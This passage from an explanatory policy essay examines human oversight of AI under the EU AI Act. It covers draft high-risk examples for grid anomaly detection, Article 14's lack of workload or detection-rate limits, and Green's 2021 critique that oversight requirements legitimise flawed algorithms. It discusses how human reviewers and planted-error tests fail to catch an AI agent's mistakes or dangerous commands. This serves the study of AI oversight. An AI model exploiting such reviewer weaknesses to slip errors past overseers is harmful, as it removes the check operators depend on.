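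The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of which AI systems are high-risk. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. AI that monitors a grid's computer network only for cyber attacks is not, and neither is AI that warns a control room of a likely power cut as one precaution among several. The Commission reasons that a false warning wouldn't cause a power cut, and that the operator can decide what to do.

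This reasoning leaves out warnings that never appear, which were the danger in Ohio. An AI version of FirstEnergy's alarm software might still count as high-risk, because the operators depended on it and it was not just an extra precaution. But operators can come to depend on an optional warning system too. One draft example excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks, because it only adds information to the operator's decision. The requirement for effective oversight could then not apply to designs that rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The final guidelines could classify these systems differently.

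These requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the necessary authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Grid operators keep control software for many years, so some systems could remain exempt for a long time.

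Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, or set a minimum review time, staffing level or detection rate for planted errors. An organisation could provide a clear display, a training course and a stop button, then give one person 1,000 decisions a day. A regulator might argue, along the lines of the worked example, that nobody can oversee the system "effectively" at that rate, but the Article gives no figure to settle the question. Requiring each organisation to measure its reviewers' detection rate at their normal workload would be more useful than setting a single limit for every industry, since 60 satellite reviews may take longer than 600 simple approvals.

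### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Some critics doubt that better rules about individual reviewers would solve the problem. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or proposed laws. Most concerned decisions about people, such as whether a judge should release a defendant before trial or social workers should investigate a family. Green used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision.

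Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do this oversight. Second, the policies therefore make poor algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the mistakes. Agencies and vendors can then blame front-line staff.

He proposed that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. He argued that adding a human reviewer shouldn't make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, but he also didn't want governments simply to remove the human and trust the algorithm.

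Green's criticism applies well to satellite fleets and security centres that promise human review without the staff to provide it. But imperfect oversight can still be useful. Bono's analysts, for example, caught some of the agent's mistakes. The right comparison is between the whole system with and without the reviewer, including what else the reviewer could do with the time. The evidence Green requires would allow this comparison, though he sets a high standard by asking agencies to show both that oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions.

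The AI Act also partly answers his claim that oversight rules excuse bad algorithms. Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and it focuses particularly on risks that remain after developers have met the others. A developer therefore can't lawfully replace the other safeguards with a human reviewer. But regulators will find it easier to check that a reviewer exists than whether the reviewer notices problems.

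Even if the public approves a system before it is used, the system may later change and its reviewers may grow complacent. For networks that run for decades, an agency would need to repeat the audits and planted tests and report the results. Public review is also difficult when the details would help an attacker, as on a submarine or in a security centre. Independent inspectors with access to the secret results could do some of the reviewing, but without the openness that Green wanted.

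To pass his test, the operator of the invented fleet would have to show that reviewers catch errors when they handle 60 reviews a day, not just in a quiet demonstration. If they missed most of the planted errors, as Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, the operator couldn't reasonably present the reviewers' approval as the fleet's main safeguard.
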